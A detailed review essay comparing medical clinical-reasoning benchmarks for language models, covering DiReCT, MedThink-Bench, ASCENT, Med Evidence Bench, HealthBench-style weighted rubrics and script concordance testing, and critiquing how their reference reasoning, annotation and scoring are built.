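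Llama 3 70B, an open model, did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo on diagnosis with the full graph, at 65.2%, but only 15.2% of its explanations matched over all observations. Results also varied by specialty, with GPT-4 Turbo right in 75.3% of neurology cases and 45.8% of cardiology cases when given the diagnostic paths.

The paper reports a significant gap between these models and human doctors. The doctors in that comparison wrote the reference, and they knew the diagnosis before they began. No other doctors took the test, so the gap measures how far the models are from the reference, not how their skill compares with doctors'.

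The graph also limits what the physicians could write. They annotated only the path to the correct diagnosis, and every link runs from a finding to a diagnosis it supports. The earlier invented case of the woman with a clot in her lung falls under pulmonary embolism, one of the 25 categories. Her swollen calf would fit easily into the graph, but the clear X-ray that made pneumonia unlikely and the normal troponin that counted against a heart attack would have no obvious place. MedCaseReasoning's reference steps often consist of this kind of reasoning against other diagnoses.

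### Physicians added evidence to 73 of the notes

Some notes did not contain enough evidence to reach the end of the path, so Wang and colleagues asked the annotators to add a plausible observation. The annotators did so in 73 notes, one in seven. For example, several notes with a diagnosis of bacterial pneumonia had a heading for the sputum culture with nothing under it. In one note, the annotators added that the culture had grown organisms consistent with *Haemophilus influenzae*, a common cause of pneumonia.

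The researchers suspect that the database had lost some of the results. They added only one observation per note and published a file that lists every change. They also tested three models on the 73 notes with and without the additions. With the additions, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 54.7% when it had the diagnostic paths, and from 26.0% to 58.9% when it had the full graph.

One added line can have this effect because someone who knew the answer wrote it to supply the decisive evidence for that answer. These 73 notes describe real patients, but the last step of the reference reasoning rests on a test result that is not on record. If the main results use the amended notes, as they appear to, restoring the originals would lower GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy from about 61% to 58% with the paths and to 56% with the full graph. The additions therefore do not overturn the main results,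 but only about 86% of the dataset can accurately be called "real clinical notes".

The additions also removed the realistic problem of reaching a diagnosis from incomplete evidence. The doctors who treated these patients may have seen results that the database lacks, or they may have diagnosed pneumonia without a positive culture, which is common. In the second case, the amended note presents an uncertain judgement as a proven one. On the original notes, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reached the right diagnosis on poor grounds, such as citing a cough as evidence that pneumonia was bacterial. With the full graph, it stopped short of a final diagnosis in 13 of the 73 cases, apparently because the evidence was missing. This is arguably the best response to such a note, but the accuracy score counts it as a failure. Anyone using DiReCT to study real-world evidence should exclude the amended notes or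 report them separately, which the published file makes easy.

### MedThink-Bench lets experts list their own steps

Zhou and colleagues drew the 500 questions in MedThink-Bench from ten public datasets, including American licensing questions, a Spanish exam for health professionals, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The researchers removed duplicates and questions with images, and experts picked questions that need several steps of reasoning. The questions cover ten areas, including diagnosis, treatment, prognosis, public health and ethics.

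Two physicians annotated each question independently, and a third wrote the final version where they differed. This procedure is stronger than DiReCT's review because it can reveal disagreements before anyone settles them. The researchers also measured agreement between annotators, but they reported the figures only in a supplement.

The annotators' qualifications are less clear. The article refers to ten "medical experts" and also to "physicians". In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues credit ten contributors with the annotation. Five work in surgery or cardiology, and the others in nursing, dentistry, biostatistics or data science. Their departments don't establish their training, and some of the second group may have medical degrees. The paper's main advantage over competing work is its annotators' expertise, so it would have helped to state each annotator's training.

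One of the questions concerns a 62-year-old man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke. He develops a fever of 38.4°C and a cough that brings up pus, and an X-ray shows a new shadow in his right lung. His white cell count is 8,900 per cubic millimetre, with 72% neutrophils. The question is which of five bacteria is the most likely cause, and the answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*. The experts' reasoning has three steps, here in paraphrase:

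1. The white cell results together with the fever suggest a bacterial infection.
2. New fever, a cough with pus and a shadow on the X-ray a week after admission suggest hospital-acquired pneumonia.
3. In early-onset hospital-acquired pneumonia without a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause.

Llama 3.3 70B answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae* but scored two out of three for its reasoning, because MedThink-Bench scores reasoning by the share of expert steps that the model's explanation supports.

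These steps are sensible, and a reader can follow them without a graph, but they have flaws. A white cell count of 8,900 is normal for an adult, so step 1 rests mostly on the fever. "Early-onset" usually means within the first four days in hospital, but this man fell ill after a week. No step explains why the other four bacteria are less likely, which is what the model got wrong. Zhou and colleagues criticised model-written references for flaws of this kind, but their own illustrative example suggests that expert-written references need checking too.

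Another drawback of public questions is that models may have seen them in training. A test for memorisation flagged 25.2% of the questions for MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, but 0.4% for GPT-4o. However, the experts' reasoning steps were new, and reasoning scores changed little on 200 questions that the test had not flagged.

### ASCENT cuts exam cases into stages

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, tried to make written exam questions present the facts more gradually, as a doctor learns them, instead of all at once. They took 1,238 questions from MedQA, a dataset of American medical licensing questions, and sorted the facts into the sections of an electronic medical record: the main complaint, the history of the illness, the physical examination, laboratory results, imaging and other tests. Each stage after the main complaint became a separate problem, for a total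 of 3,078, including 305 for testing. The reference for each problem gives the disease or type of disease to suspect at that point, called the impression, and a reason for it.

In an example from the paper, a 29-year-old woman has extreme fatigue and joint pain. The impression at this stage is "autoimmune diseases", and the reason is that these should be suspected in a young woman with such symptoms. Blood tests then show antibodies typical of lupus, a probable false positive for syphilis, and slow clotting in one test. The impression becomes antiphospholipid syndrome, a disorder in which antibodies promote blood clots and miscarriages.

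Language models wrote the first drafts of ASCENT's reference reasoning, though "clinician-annotated" is still a fair description. For 680 questions, four board-certified physicians worked from the output of a small Llama model. For the other 558, DeepSeek-R1 rearranged reasoning that another language model had produced. A board-certified physician and a medical student reviewed both sets, and a third reviewer checked the format.

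| Draft written by | Questions | No edit | Minor edits | Major edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 680 | 0% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 558 | 57.1% | 25.5% | 17.5% |

For about 320 questions, a quarter of the total, the reference is therefore text that a language model wrote and reviewers approved unchanged. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek-R1's better drafts. That is plausible, but the two sets also had different reviewers, since the four physicians worked only on the Llama drafts. Reviewers may also be more willing to accept a fluent draft. The edit rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

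ASCENT acknowledges that it lacks a full analysis of agreement between its annotators. It also has no human score on the test. The weighted kappa of 0.78 it reports measures agreement between two language models used as graders, so it does not show whether two physicians would have written the same impression.

This matters because the scoring depends on how specific an impression is. A grader marks each of the model's impressions as correct, too specific, too broad or otherwise wrong, and only correct ones count as successes. If the reference impression is "respiratory disorder", a model that names a particular lung disease gets no credit. In the example above, a model that gave lupus as its impression at the first stage would probably get no credit, even though the blood tests later support it. Choi and colleagues recognise that the right level of detail is partly subjective.

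ASCENT's main score also leaves out the written reasons, because it is an F1 score for the impressions alone. One physician rated the models' reasons, but on only 20 problems. ASCENT therefore tests intermediate conclusions more than the arguments for them.

### What the ASCENT scores show

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest F1 score, 0.72, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 0.65, GPT-5.2 at 0.53 and GPT-4o at 0.49. Most models did worst at the first stage, where they had the least information. o3-mini's score rose from 0.66 at the first stage to 0.76 at the third and stayed there.

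GPT-5.2 did much worse than o3-mini, which is odd for a newer and generally stronger model. Choi and colleagues suggest that the task rewards models specialised in reasoning, but they ran GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode. Its recall was 0.65 and its precision only 0.44, so it found many of the expected impressions but added many that the reference didn't contain. Listing many possibilities early in a case may be poor judgement, or it may be reasonable caution that the format penalises.

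Training on ASCENT produced a similar pattern in reverse, raising the score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, from 0.43 to 0.54, almost entirely through better precision. The researchers conclude that the model learned to make more focused diagnoses. It could also have learned how much detail these annotators prefer. Testing it on cases from other annotators would help distinguish the two explanations.

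In all these results, the model received the correct impressions from earlier stages. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier answers, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and it never recovered after a wrong impression. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that early errors spread through the later stages. However, the score also fell from 0.66 to 0.14 at the first scored stage, where there is no earlier impression to get wrong. Something else must have differed between the two set-ups, and until someone identifies it, the 0.10 is not a reliable measure of how errors spread.

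### MedThinkVQA does the same for medical images

In radiology, much of the reference reasoning already exists. In *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark MedThinkVQA from 8,067 teaching cases in Eurorad, a peer-reviewed database run by the European Society of Radiology. The radiologists who submitted the cases had written a caption for each image, a summary of the findings and a discussion of the diagnosis. These texts serve as references for three stages of a model's work: reading each image, combining the findings, and choosing among five diagnoses.

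The 720 test cases have about eight images each. To make sure the cases required the images, Yao and colleagues removed those that four text-only models could all solve from the patient's history, then repeated the process with four more models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best accuracy, 57.2%. In a sample of 200 cases, giving four other models the radiologists' summary raised their accuracy by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that reading and combining images is the main obstacle. The gain may somewhat overstate the difficulty of that step, because a radiologist who knows the diagnosis tends to mention the findings that point to it.

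Two medical experts also checked 202 steps of model reasoning for errors, with a kappa of 0.82. Like ASCENT's figure, this kappa applies to the marking of the models' output, not to the writing of the reference.

### Labour, realism and freedom

| | DiReCT | MedThink-Bench | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 511 hospital notes | 500 exam and research questions | 1,238 exam questions |
| First version of the reasoning | Nine physicians | Two physicians per question | Language models |
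| Check | Three senior experts | Third physician if the two disagree | Physician and medical student |
| What annotators record | Observation, reason and place in a graph | List of steps | Impression and reason at each stage |

DiReCT probably took the most work per case. Its physicians read notes of about a thousand tokens (word fragments), and specialists built the graphs before annotation could start. MedThink-Bench needed at least a thousand separate annotations for 500 questions. ASCENT saved labour by starting from drafts, which allowed it to cover more than twice as many cases but left some doubt about whose reasoning the reference contains.

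DiReCT is also the most realistic of the three, even with the 73 amended notes. Its physicians had to find the relevant lines among many irrelevant ones, whereas an exam writer has already done most of that selection. Splitting an exam question into stages does not undo the selection because, as Choi and colleagues point out, doctors order tests to check what they suspect, so the later tests in a vignette already reflect earlier suspicions. But DiReCT's notes are untypical in having only one diagnosis each, since few intensive care patients leave hospital with just one.

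DiReCT has the most realistic source but the tightest format, while MedThink-Bench has tidy questions and lets experts write whatever steps they think necessary. ASCENT falls in between. Its annotators could choose any impression, but where new findings did not change it, the reference contains a stock sentence saying that the previous impression is retained. A doctor might have added, for instance, that a normal result made a rival diagnosis less likely.

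A strict format makes references more consistent, which helps scoring, but it also makes agreement between physicians less informative. If two physicians annotated the same DiReCT note and produced identical chains, much of that agreement would come from the graph both were told to follow. Two physicians independently writing the same steps for a MedThink-Bench question would be better evidence that the steps follow from the case itself.

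## How can each scoring criterion be traced to clinical evidence?

A reader who doubts an expert-written step in MedThink-Bench, such as the claim about the most common cause of hospital-acquired pneumonia, has to look it up elsewhere. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark that includes its sources. Each expected answer is divided into scoring criteria, which a response either meets or does not meet, and every criterion that makes a medical claim is linked to the passage that supports it.

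The benchmark has 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria at three levels.

| Level | Items | Criteria | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline's recommendation |
| Standard scenarios | 852 | 3,100 | A short case with a clear question and the facts needed to answer it |
| Laboratory reports | 365 | 2,992 | A real patient's full report, with little background and no stated problem |

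Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals worked on it. Two defined the scope, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence, and two settled disputes.

### From a criterion to a sentence in a guideline

The evidence comes from a fixed collection of about 40,000 documents. Current guidelines and regulators' safety documents have priority, followed by professional consensus statements and then textbooks. Each claim has a versioned evidence record that lists the document's issuer, year and version, the exact passage, and the conditions under which the passage applies, such as the patient group, laboratory method, unit and threshold.

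One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a laboratory report from a patient with fatty liver disease, for whom the model should judge the risk of fibrosis, or scarring. What follows is an invented version with a real formula and a commonly used cutoff. The patient is 60, with a platelet count of 180 billion per litre. Two liver enzymes, AST and ALT, are at 70 and 64 units per litre. The FIB-4 index combines these values:

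FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT) = (60 × 70) / (180 × 8) = 2.9

| Link in the chain | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The response concludes that the risk of advanced fibrosis is high |
| Medical claim | In adults with fatty liver disease, a FIB-4 above 2.67 suggests a high risk of advanced fibrosis |
| Evidence record | Issuer, year, version and region of the guideline; patient group; cutoff; certainty of the evidence |
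| Source text | The sentence in the guideline that gives the cutoff |

Someone who disagrees with the criterion can now point to the faulty link. For example, a later version of the guideline may have changed the cutoff, or the claim may be stronger than the sentence that supports it. The physicians had to match their wording to the strength of the evidence, distinguishing "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of". A criterion requiring a diagnosis of cirrhosis from this one index would break that rule.

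### How the audit works

Before a criterion could enter the benchmark, a language model, gpt-oss-120b, audited it against the document collection. The model split the criterion into separate claims, retrieved passages, checked calculations and units, and compared the conditions in each passage with the patient's details. It then gave the criterion one of three labels:

- **Verified:** the passage supports the claim and applies to this patient, as in the chain above.
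- **Insufficient evidence:** the collection does not support the claim. This would happen if the criterion also demanded a repeat test after three months and no document gave that interval.
- **Applicability mismatch:** the passage is genuine, but it does not fit the patient. Many guidelines use a FIB-4 of 1.3 as the lower cutoff for further tests but raise it to 2.0 for people over 65. A criterion that applied 1.3 to a 70-year-old would receive this label.

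The third label is the most useful addition, because a citation check alone would have passed that criterion. Physicians reviewed every finding, revised the criterion or its evidence, and resubmitted it until they could confirm the whole chain. When guidelines conflicted, independent experts decided.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how many criteria failed the first audit or how often physicians overruled the model, so it is hard to tell how much the audit improved the benchmark. Outsiders also can't yet inspect most of the chains, because the paper illustrates the full chain for only two criteria and its data statement lists only a public leaderboard and a description of the benchmark.

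### HealthBench gives criteria positive and negative points

The builders must also decide how much each criterion is worth. The best-known scheme comes from OpenAI's HealthBench (2025). *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or undesirable behaviour. The score is the sum of all points, positive and negative, divided by the positive points available. Scores below 0 count as 0. Later benchmarks such as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on summarising clinical evidence, use the same formula.

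In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give a worked example from tests of their company's medical assistant. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling.

| Criterion | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | Not met, 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Met, −10 |
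| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Met, +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | Not met, 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the score is 0. If the response had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. The omission lowers the total by 20 points because the physicians listed it twice, once as a reward for including the advice and once as a penalty for leaving it out.

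In another of their examples, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is deteriorating quickly, and the response again fails to recommend emergency care. This time no criterion penalizes the omission, and the response scores 0.5. The effect of a dangerous omission on a HealthBench score therefore depends on how the physicians happened to write the criteria.

*GAPS* (2025), a benchmark that generates its criteria from guidelines, criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for its weights and no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence. The missing link may be less serious than it sounds, because physicians who write criteria from their own judgement seem to stay close to the guidelines anyway. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark built from clinicians' conversations, and traced about 86% of its clinical criteria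 to a passage in a guideline or similar document.

The objection to the weights also applies to Med Evidence Bench. Its physicians sensibly set weights according to clinical importance and potential harm, but the source passage supports only the medical claim, not the weight, such as three points for calculating FIB-4 or four for recommending a scan.

### Do models miss what matters most?

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) weights its scoring criteria to test whether models miss the most important points. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases, such as a ruptured aortic aneurysm at a hospital without vascular surgeons. They divided the ideal answers into 184 criteria, each with a weight from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical) and, where appropriate, a guideline source.

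| Weight | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical ones, which Ismail and colleagues call an "inversion of clinical priority". That phrase is too strong, because there are only ten trivial criteria and performance does not fall steadily from weight 3 to weight 5. Gemini did slightly better on critical criteria than on those of medium importance. The models also met all five criteria about style and seven of the eight about following instructions, so the trivial criteria may be largely about formatting. It is safer to conclude that the models did the simple things well and missed more than half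 of the clinical content, whatever its importance.

The rates are also low partly because Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models averaged below 0.60 on it. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were not met by any model, but 33 of those come from one case, about a woman with severe asthma who is expecting twins and has pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Without that case, the share of critical criteria that every model missed falls from 51% to 31%.

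The central criterion in that case was that labetalol, a standard drug for pre-eclampsia, is relatively contraindicated in asthma, meaning that doctors should weigh its risks against its benefits. All three models flagged the risk but labelled the drug simply contraindicated, so they received no credit.

The weights have little effect on the overall result. More than half of the criteria have the top weight, and together they account for 70% of the points. If every criterion counted equally, each model's share of the points across the five cases would rise by only about two percentage points (Claude's, for example, from 42.7% to 45.1%). Jiang and colleagues recommend going further than weighting, by capping the score of any answer that misses a safety-critical item, however good the rest of it is.

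### The Evidence Trace Score

Med Evidence Bench has a severe version of such a cap, but omitting expected content alone does not trigger it; the response must contain an error. A model's Evidence Trace Score is the points it earns divided by the points available, but an item with any safety-critical error earns nothing. The physicians listed these errors in advance. They include altering a patient's results, misusing a threshold, skipping a required calculation, and presenting a possibility as a firm diagnosis.

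In the example of the invented liver patient, the five rows with points correspond to the stages into which Zhao and colleagues divide the reasoning about a laboratory report.

| Stage | Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | Notes the raised liver enzymes | 2 | Yes |
| Calculation | Calculates FIB-4 as about 2.9 | 3 | Yes |
| Evidence matching | States the cutoff of 2.67 and names a source for it | 3 | No |
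| Evidence application | Concludes that the risk of advanced fibrosis is high | 4 | Yes |
| Recommendation | Recommends a liver stiffness scan | 3 | No |
| Safety-critical error | Says that the patient definitely has cirrhosis | −5 | No |

The response earns 9 of the 15 points, so its score is 0.60. If it also included the statement that the patient definitely has cirrhosis, its score would be 0, whereas HealthBench's formula would give it (9 − 5) / 15, or 0.27.

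To score several items together, the benchmark divides the total points earned by the total points available. If the same model earns full marks on a second item worth 5 points, its overall score is 14/20, or 0.70, rather than 0.80, the average of 0.60 and 1. With the cirrhosis error, the overall score would be 5/20, or 0.25.

Any error on the list removes all of an answer's points, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect the main score. A minor error loses as many points as a fatal one, and a good answer loses more than a poor one. Zhao and colleagues use the penalty sizes only in a separate safety score.

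### How ten models scored

All ten models answered nearly every guideline knowledge question correctly, getting 311 to 318 of 319 right (scores of 0.975 to 0.997). Scores were lower on the standard scenarios (0.292 to 0.658) and the laboratory reports (0.182 to 0.447).

Baichuan-M4, a medical model, ranked first on the standard scenarios. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, ranked first on the laboratory reports but seventh on the standard scenarios. Qwen3.8-Max, a general model, fell from third on the standard scenarios to ninth on the laboratory reports. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.19, but with only ten models the 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the rankings could be fairly similar or partly reversed.

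The drop in scores across levels is consistent with models knowing the guidelines but being unable to use them, but it doesn't prove this because the levels differ in too many other ways. Guideline questions name the guideline and offer a list of answers, while the other two levels require free text. The prompts for laboratory reports are about seven times as long as those for standard scenarios. Each laboratory report item also has about six criteria that earn points, compared with fewer than three for a standard scenario, and twice as many safety-critical errors to avoid.

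The stage scores for the laboratory reports show where the models lost points. These scores are calculated without the rule that a safety-critical error removes all points.

| Stage | Mean of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
| Calculation | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Evidence matching | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
| Evidence application | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
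| Recommendation | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |
| Avoiding safety-critical errors | 0.955 | 0.926–0.982 |

The models usually noticed the abnormal results, but they seldom stated the relevant rule or recommended what the physicians expected. Scores for evidence matching were low partly because the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case and didn't tell the models everything they needed to include. To earn these points, a response had to state the rule and name a source, most often a Chinese guideline or consensus statement. Every model scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, which suggests that some responses used the right rule without naming a source. Evidence matching accounts for nearly a third of the criteria that earn points in the laboratory reports, so omitting sources could lower a model's total considerably.

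Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that a named source lets a clinician verify the advice. That is a good reason to want sources, but it would be fairer to test whether models can supply them by asking for them in the prompt. The low recommendation score may have a similar cause, since someone asked to interpret a report may not go on to plan the next steps.

The safety rule probably explains little of the low total. The models triggered about 4.5% of the available penalty points. If the penalties were equal in size, the rule would affect at most 9% of an average model's reports.

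Other reasons for caution are that each model answered only once and that longer answers tended to score higher. The automated grader agreed well with physicians overall but was less reliable on evidence application, where physicians also agreed least with one another. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison, GPT-5.6-sol, dates from July 2026, and stronger models have since appeared.

No physicians took the test, so we can't say that a score of 0.447 is worse than a doctor's. Zheng and colleagues did test physicians on ClinConsensus, another Chinese benchmark, which has 30 equally weighted criteria per case. The physicians wrote answers to 285 of its cases and met only 34% of the criteria. Either they left out much that was important, or the criteria include much that a competent doctor wouldn't write down.

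### When the guideline is wrong, out of date or a poor fit

A traced criterion is only as good as its source. Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI relies too heavily on guidelines and expert opinion as ground truth, when treatments should be judged by what happens to patients. They describe a woman with recurrent pancreatitis and a variant in the gene linked to cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved. When Kaul and Khurshid had a language model check possible answers against the drug's official label, it marked "ineffective" as correct. The label doesn't discuss this use, so it provides no evidence that the drug fails, though a single recovery is only weak evidence that it works.

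Sources also go out of date. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built test cases from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. Between the December 2025 and September 2026 editions, they found substantive clinical changes in 140 of 283 revised American topics. A benchmark that kept the older edition would mark some up-to-date answers wrong. The versioned records in Med Evidence Bench should make the affected criteria easier to find than an ordinary list would, but Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested this through a guideline revision.

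The right answer can also depend on the country. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 scenarios for which the American and international editions require different answers, and the models they tested scored 11 points higher on the American versions. Med Evidence Bench relies mainly on Chinese sources, so a response based on equivalent international guidance may not receive credit, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

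The audit's applicability check can test whether a guideline fits a patient, but only for conditions that someone has recorded. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who struggled to keep up with her tablets. She took furosemide for swelling caused by another of her drugs, diltiazem. The furosemide worsened her low potassium, for which she took a further drug. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, the system that did best on Zhao and colleagues' laboratory reports, recommended increasing the furosemide and described its answer as guideline-directed. This may partly be the system's error, since heart failure guidelines advise against diltiazem in patients like her. But an audit that checked her age, diagnosis and test results against a passage about furosemide could find no mismatch, because the problem was the order in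 which she had started the drugs.

Doctors often depart from guidelines, sometimes for good reasons, such as a patient's other illnesses or preferences. Nine primary care physicians answered 200 of Bergamaschi and colleagues' cases without AI help, and they fully met the reference in only 50.5% of them. More than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist care, so unfamiliarity explains some of the shortfall. However, an automated grader classed only 2% of their plans as major deviations, the category for unsafe treatment or a missed life-threatening sign.

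## Can a panel's changing beliefs serve as the reference?

When doctors depart from a guideline, or disagree with each other, they have often just given the same finding a different weight. Benchmark builders usually settle such differences before they score anything. The script concordance test, a decades-old format from medical education, keeps them in the answer key. (A "script" here is a clinician's organised knowledge of how a disease usually presents.)

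Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013), in *Script concordance testing*, illustrate the format with a 58-year-old woman who has had attacks of vertigo for two weeks and feels well in between. The examinee considers a possible diagnosis, benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, in which certain head movements set off brief spells of dizziness, and then learns that the woman's attacks last 30 minutes. The examinee rates how this changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (ruled out, or almost) to +2 (certain, or almost). Attacks caused by this condition normally last under a minute, so most clinicians would presumably choose a negative number, but they could reasonably differ over which one.

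A 0 means that the finding makes no difference. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) stresses that 0 is not an option for people without an opinion, because it takes experience to say that a finding has no bearing on a case.

### How a divided panel becomes an answer key

The key comes from a panel of experienced clinicians who take the test individually. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* works through a question with a panel of ten:

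| Answer | Panel members | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0/6 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0/6 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 | 1 |
| +2 | 3 | 3/6 | 0.50 |

An examinee's score is the average credit over all questions, as a percentage. If the ten panel members were scored the same way, they would average 77% on this question: (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) / 10. To score 100%, an examinee must always pick the panel's most popular answer, which few individual experts would do.

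Some disagreement in the panel is useful. If everyone agrees on a question, it works like an ordinary multiple-choice question, and if the answers scatter evenly, it is probably ambiguous. Lubarsky and colleagues prefer questions whose answers cluster around a favourite. They recommend at least 15 panel members for an important examination, with little benefit beyond 20. On average, the builders of published tests discarded a quarter of their questions after looking at the responses.

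The main evidence that the scores mean something is that they rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4% and 105 students averaged 64.9%. Fourth-year students outscored third-year students, by 68.9% to 64.0%. These differences are real but not large. The 5.5-point gap between practitioners and students is smaller than the standard deviation of the students' scores (6.3 points), so many students must have scored above the practitioners' average.

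### Do cautious answers score better?

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) raised three objections in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* and concluded that they could not recommend this kind of scoring.

The first objection is that partial credit makes the key logically inconsistent. Suppose five panel members choose +1 ("more likely"), four choose −1 ("less likely") and one chooses 0 ("no change"). These answers then earn credits of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The two contradictory answers earn high marks, while the answer halfway between them earns little. The split may reflect honest uncertainty among the experts, but it is hard to see why an examinee who answers "no change" should lose most of the credit.

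They also object to how studies measured the test's reliability. The studies had mostly reported coefficient alpha, which reflects how far examinees who do well on some questions also do well on the others. Lineberry and colleagues found that these studies generally ignored other sources of error, such as differences between the keys that different panels would produce, or changes in a person's score from one day to another.

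The third objection, which matters most for language models, is that answers at the ends of the scale have a lower expected credit than answers near the middle. Lineberry and colleagues attribute this to the rules for choosing questions, combined with a statistical artefact of the format. Findings that settle a diagnosis tend to draw a +2 or −2 from nearly the whole panel, so builders who want some disagreement have a reason to drop them. When a panel does vary around +2, it can only vary towards the middle, so the middle answers get the partial credit.

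In the reanalysed test, examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2, and someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most examinees who used the scale as intended.

Supporters of the format have conceded part of this. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) found that random guessing did not help, but answering 0 to every question inflated scores, which they call a significant threat to the test's validity. They propose limiting the share of questions on which the panel's most common answer is 0. In *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2018) studied students' avoidance of extreme answers and similarly concluded that a test should balance questions on which the panel's most common answer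 is extreme with questions on which it is near the middle of the scale.

So avoiding extreme answers can raise scores, at least on a badly balanced test. Balancing the test should reduce this advantage, but it doesn't address the contradictory credits or the chance that another panel would have produced a different answer key.

### Ten models and 750 questions

McCoy and colleagues (2025) turned the format into a benchmark for language models. They assembled 750 questions from ten international datasets, nine of which had not been public, and tested ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results, which were well below what similar models score on multiple-choice medical examinations. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%.

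For comparison, the datasets included answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors). Models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The physicians had some advantage because doctors like them had set the answer key. The test is meant to reward trainees for answering like members of the profession they hope to join. A low score for a language model shows that its answers differ from those of doctors, but one has to examine the answers to learn whether the difference is a fault.

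Jiang and colleagues report that the models chose −2 and +2 disproportionately often and underused the neutral answer. McCoy and colleagues call this "striking overconfidence".

Some of it could come from how the models read the scale. On the question with the panel of ten, a model that answers +2 agrees in direction with nine of the ten experts but scores only 0.5, whether it believes the diagnosis is nearly certain or takes +2 to mean only that the finding is strong evidence. Lineberry and colleagues' third objection suggests that the scoring penalises extreme answers more than they deserve. Marking the same answers on a three-point scale (less likely, no change, more likely) would help separate the two explanations.

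The models' failure to use 0 is harder to excuse, because no reading of the scale turns "no change" into "more likely". In about 30% of the questions, the new finding was irrelevant. McCoy said in The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* that clinicians recognised and ignored these findings, while the models treated them as significant about 90% of the time. A model that answered 0 to everything would get all of these questions right, so a low error rate here would be impressive only alongside good results on the other 70%.

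McCoy suspects that developers' efforts to make models confident and helpful cause their overconfidence. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) adds that some recent improvements to the models' reasoning made it worse. The scores, which come from models that are now old, give this mixed support. In the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, which covered only four models, the reasoning model o1-preview scored five points below GPT-4o. But o3, which came first in the final version, is also a reasoning model. Training a model to reason at length may well push its answers towards the extremes, but evidently it does not have to lower the total score.

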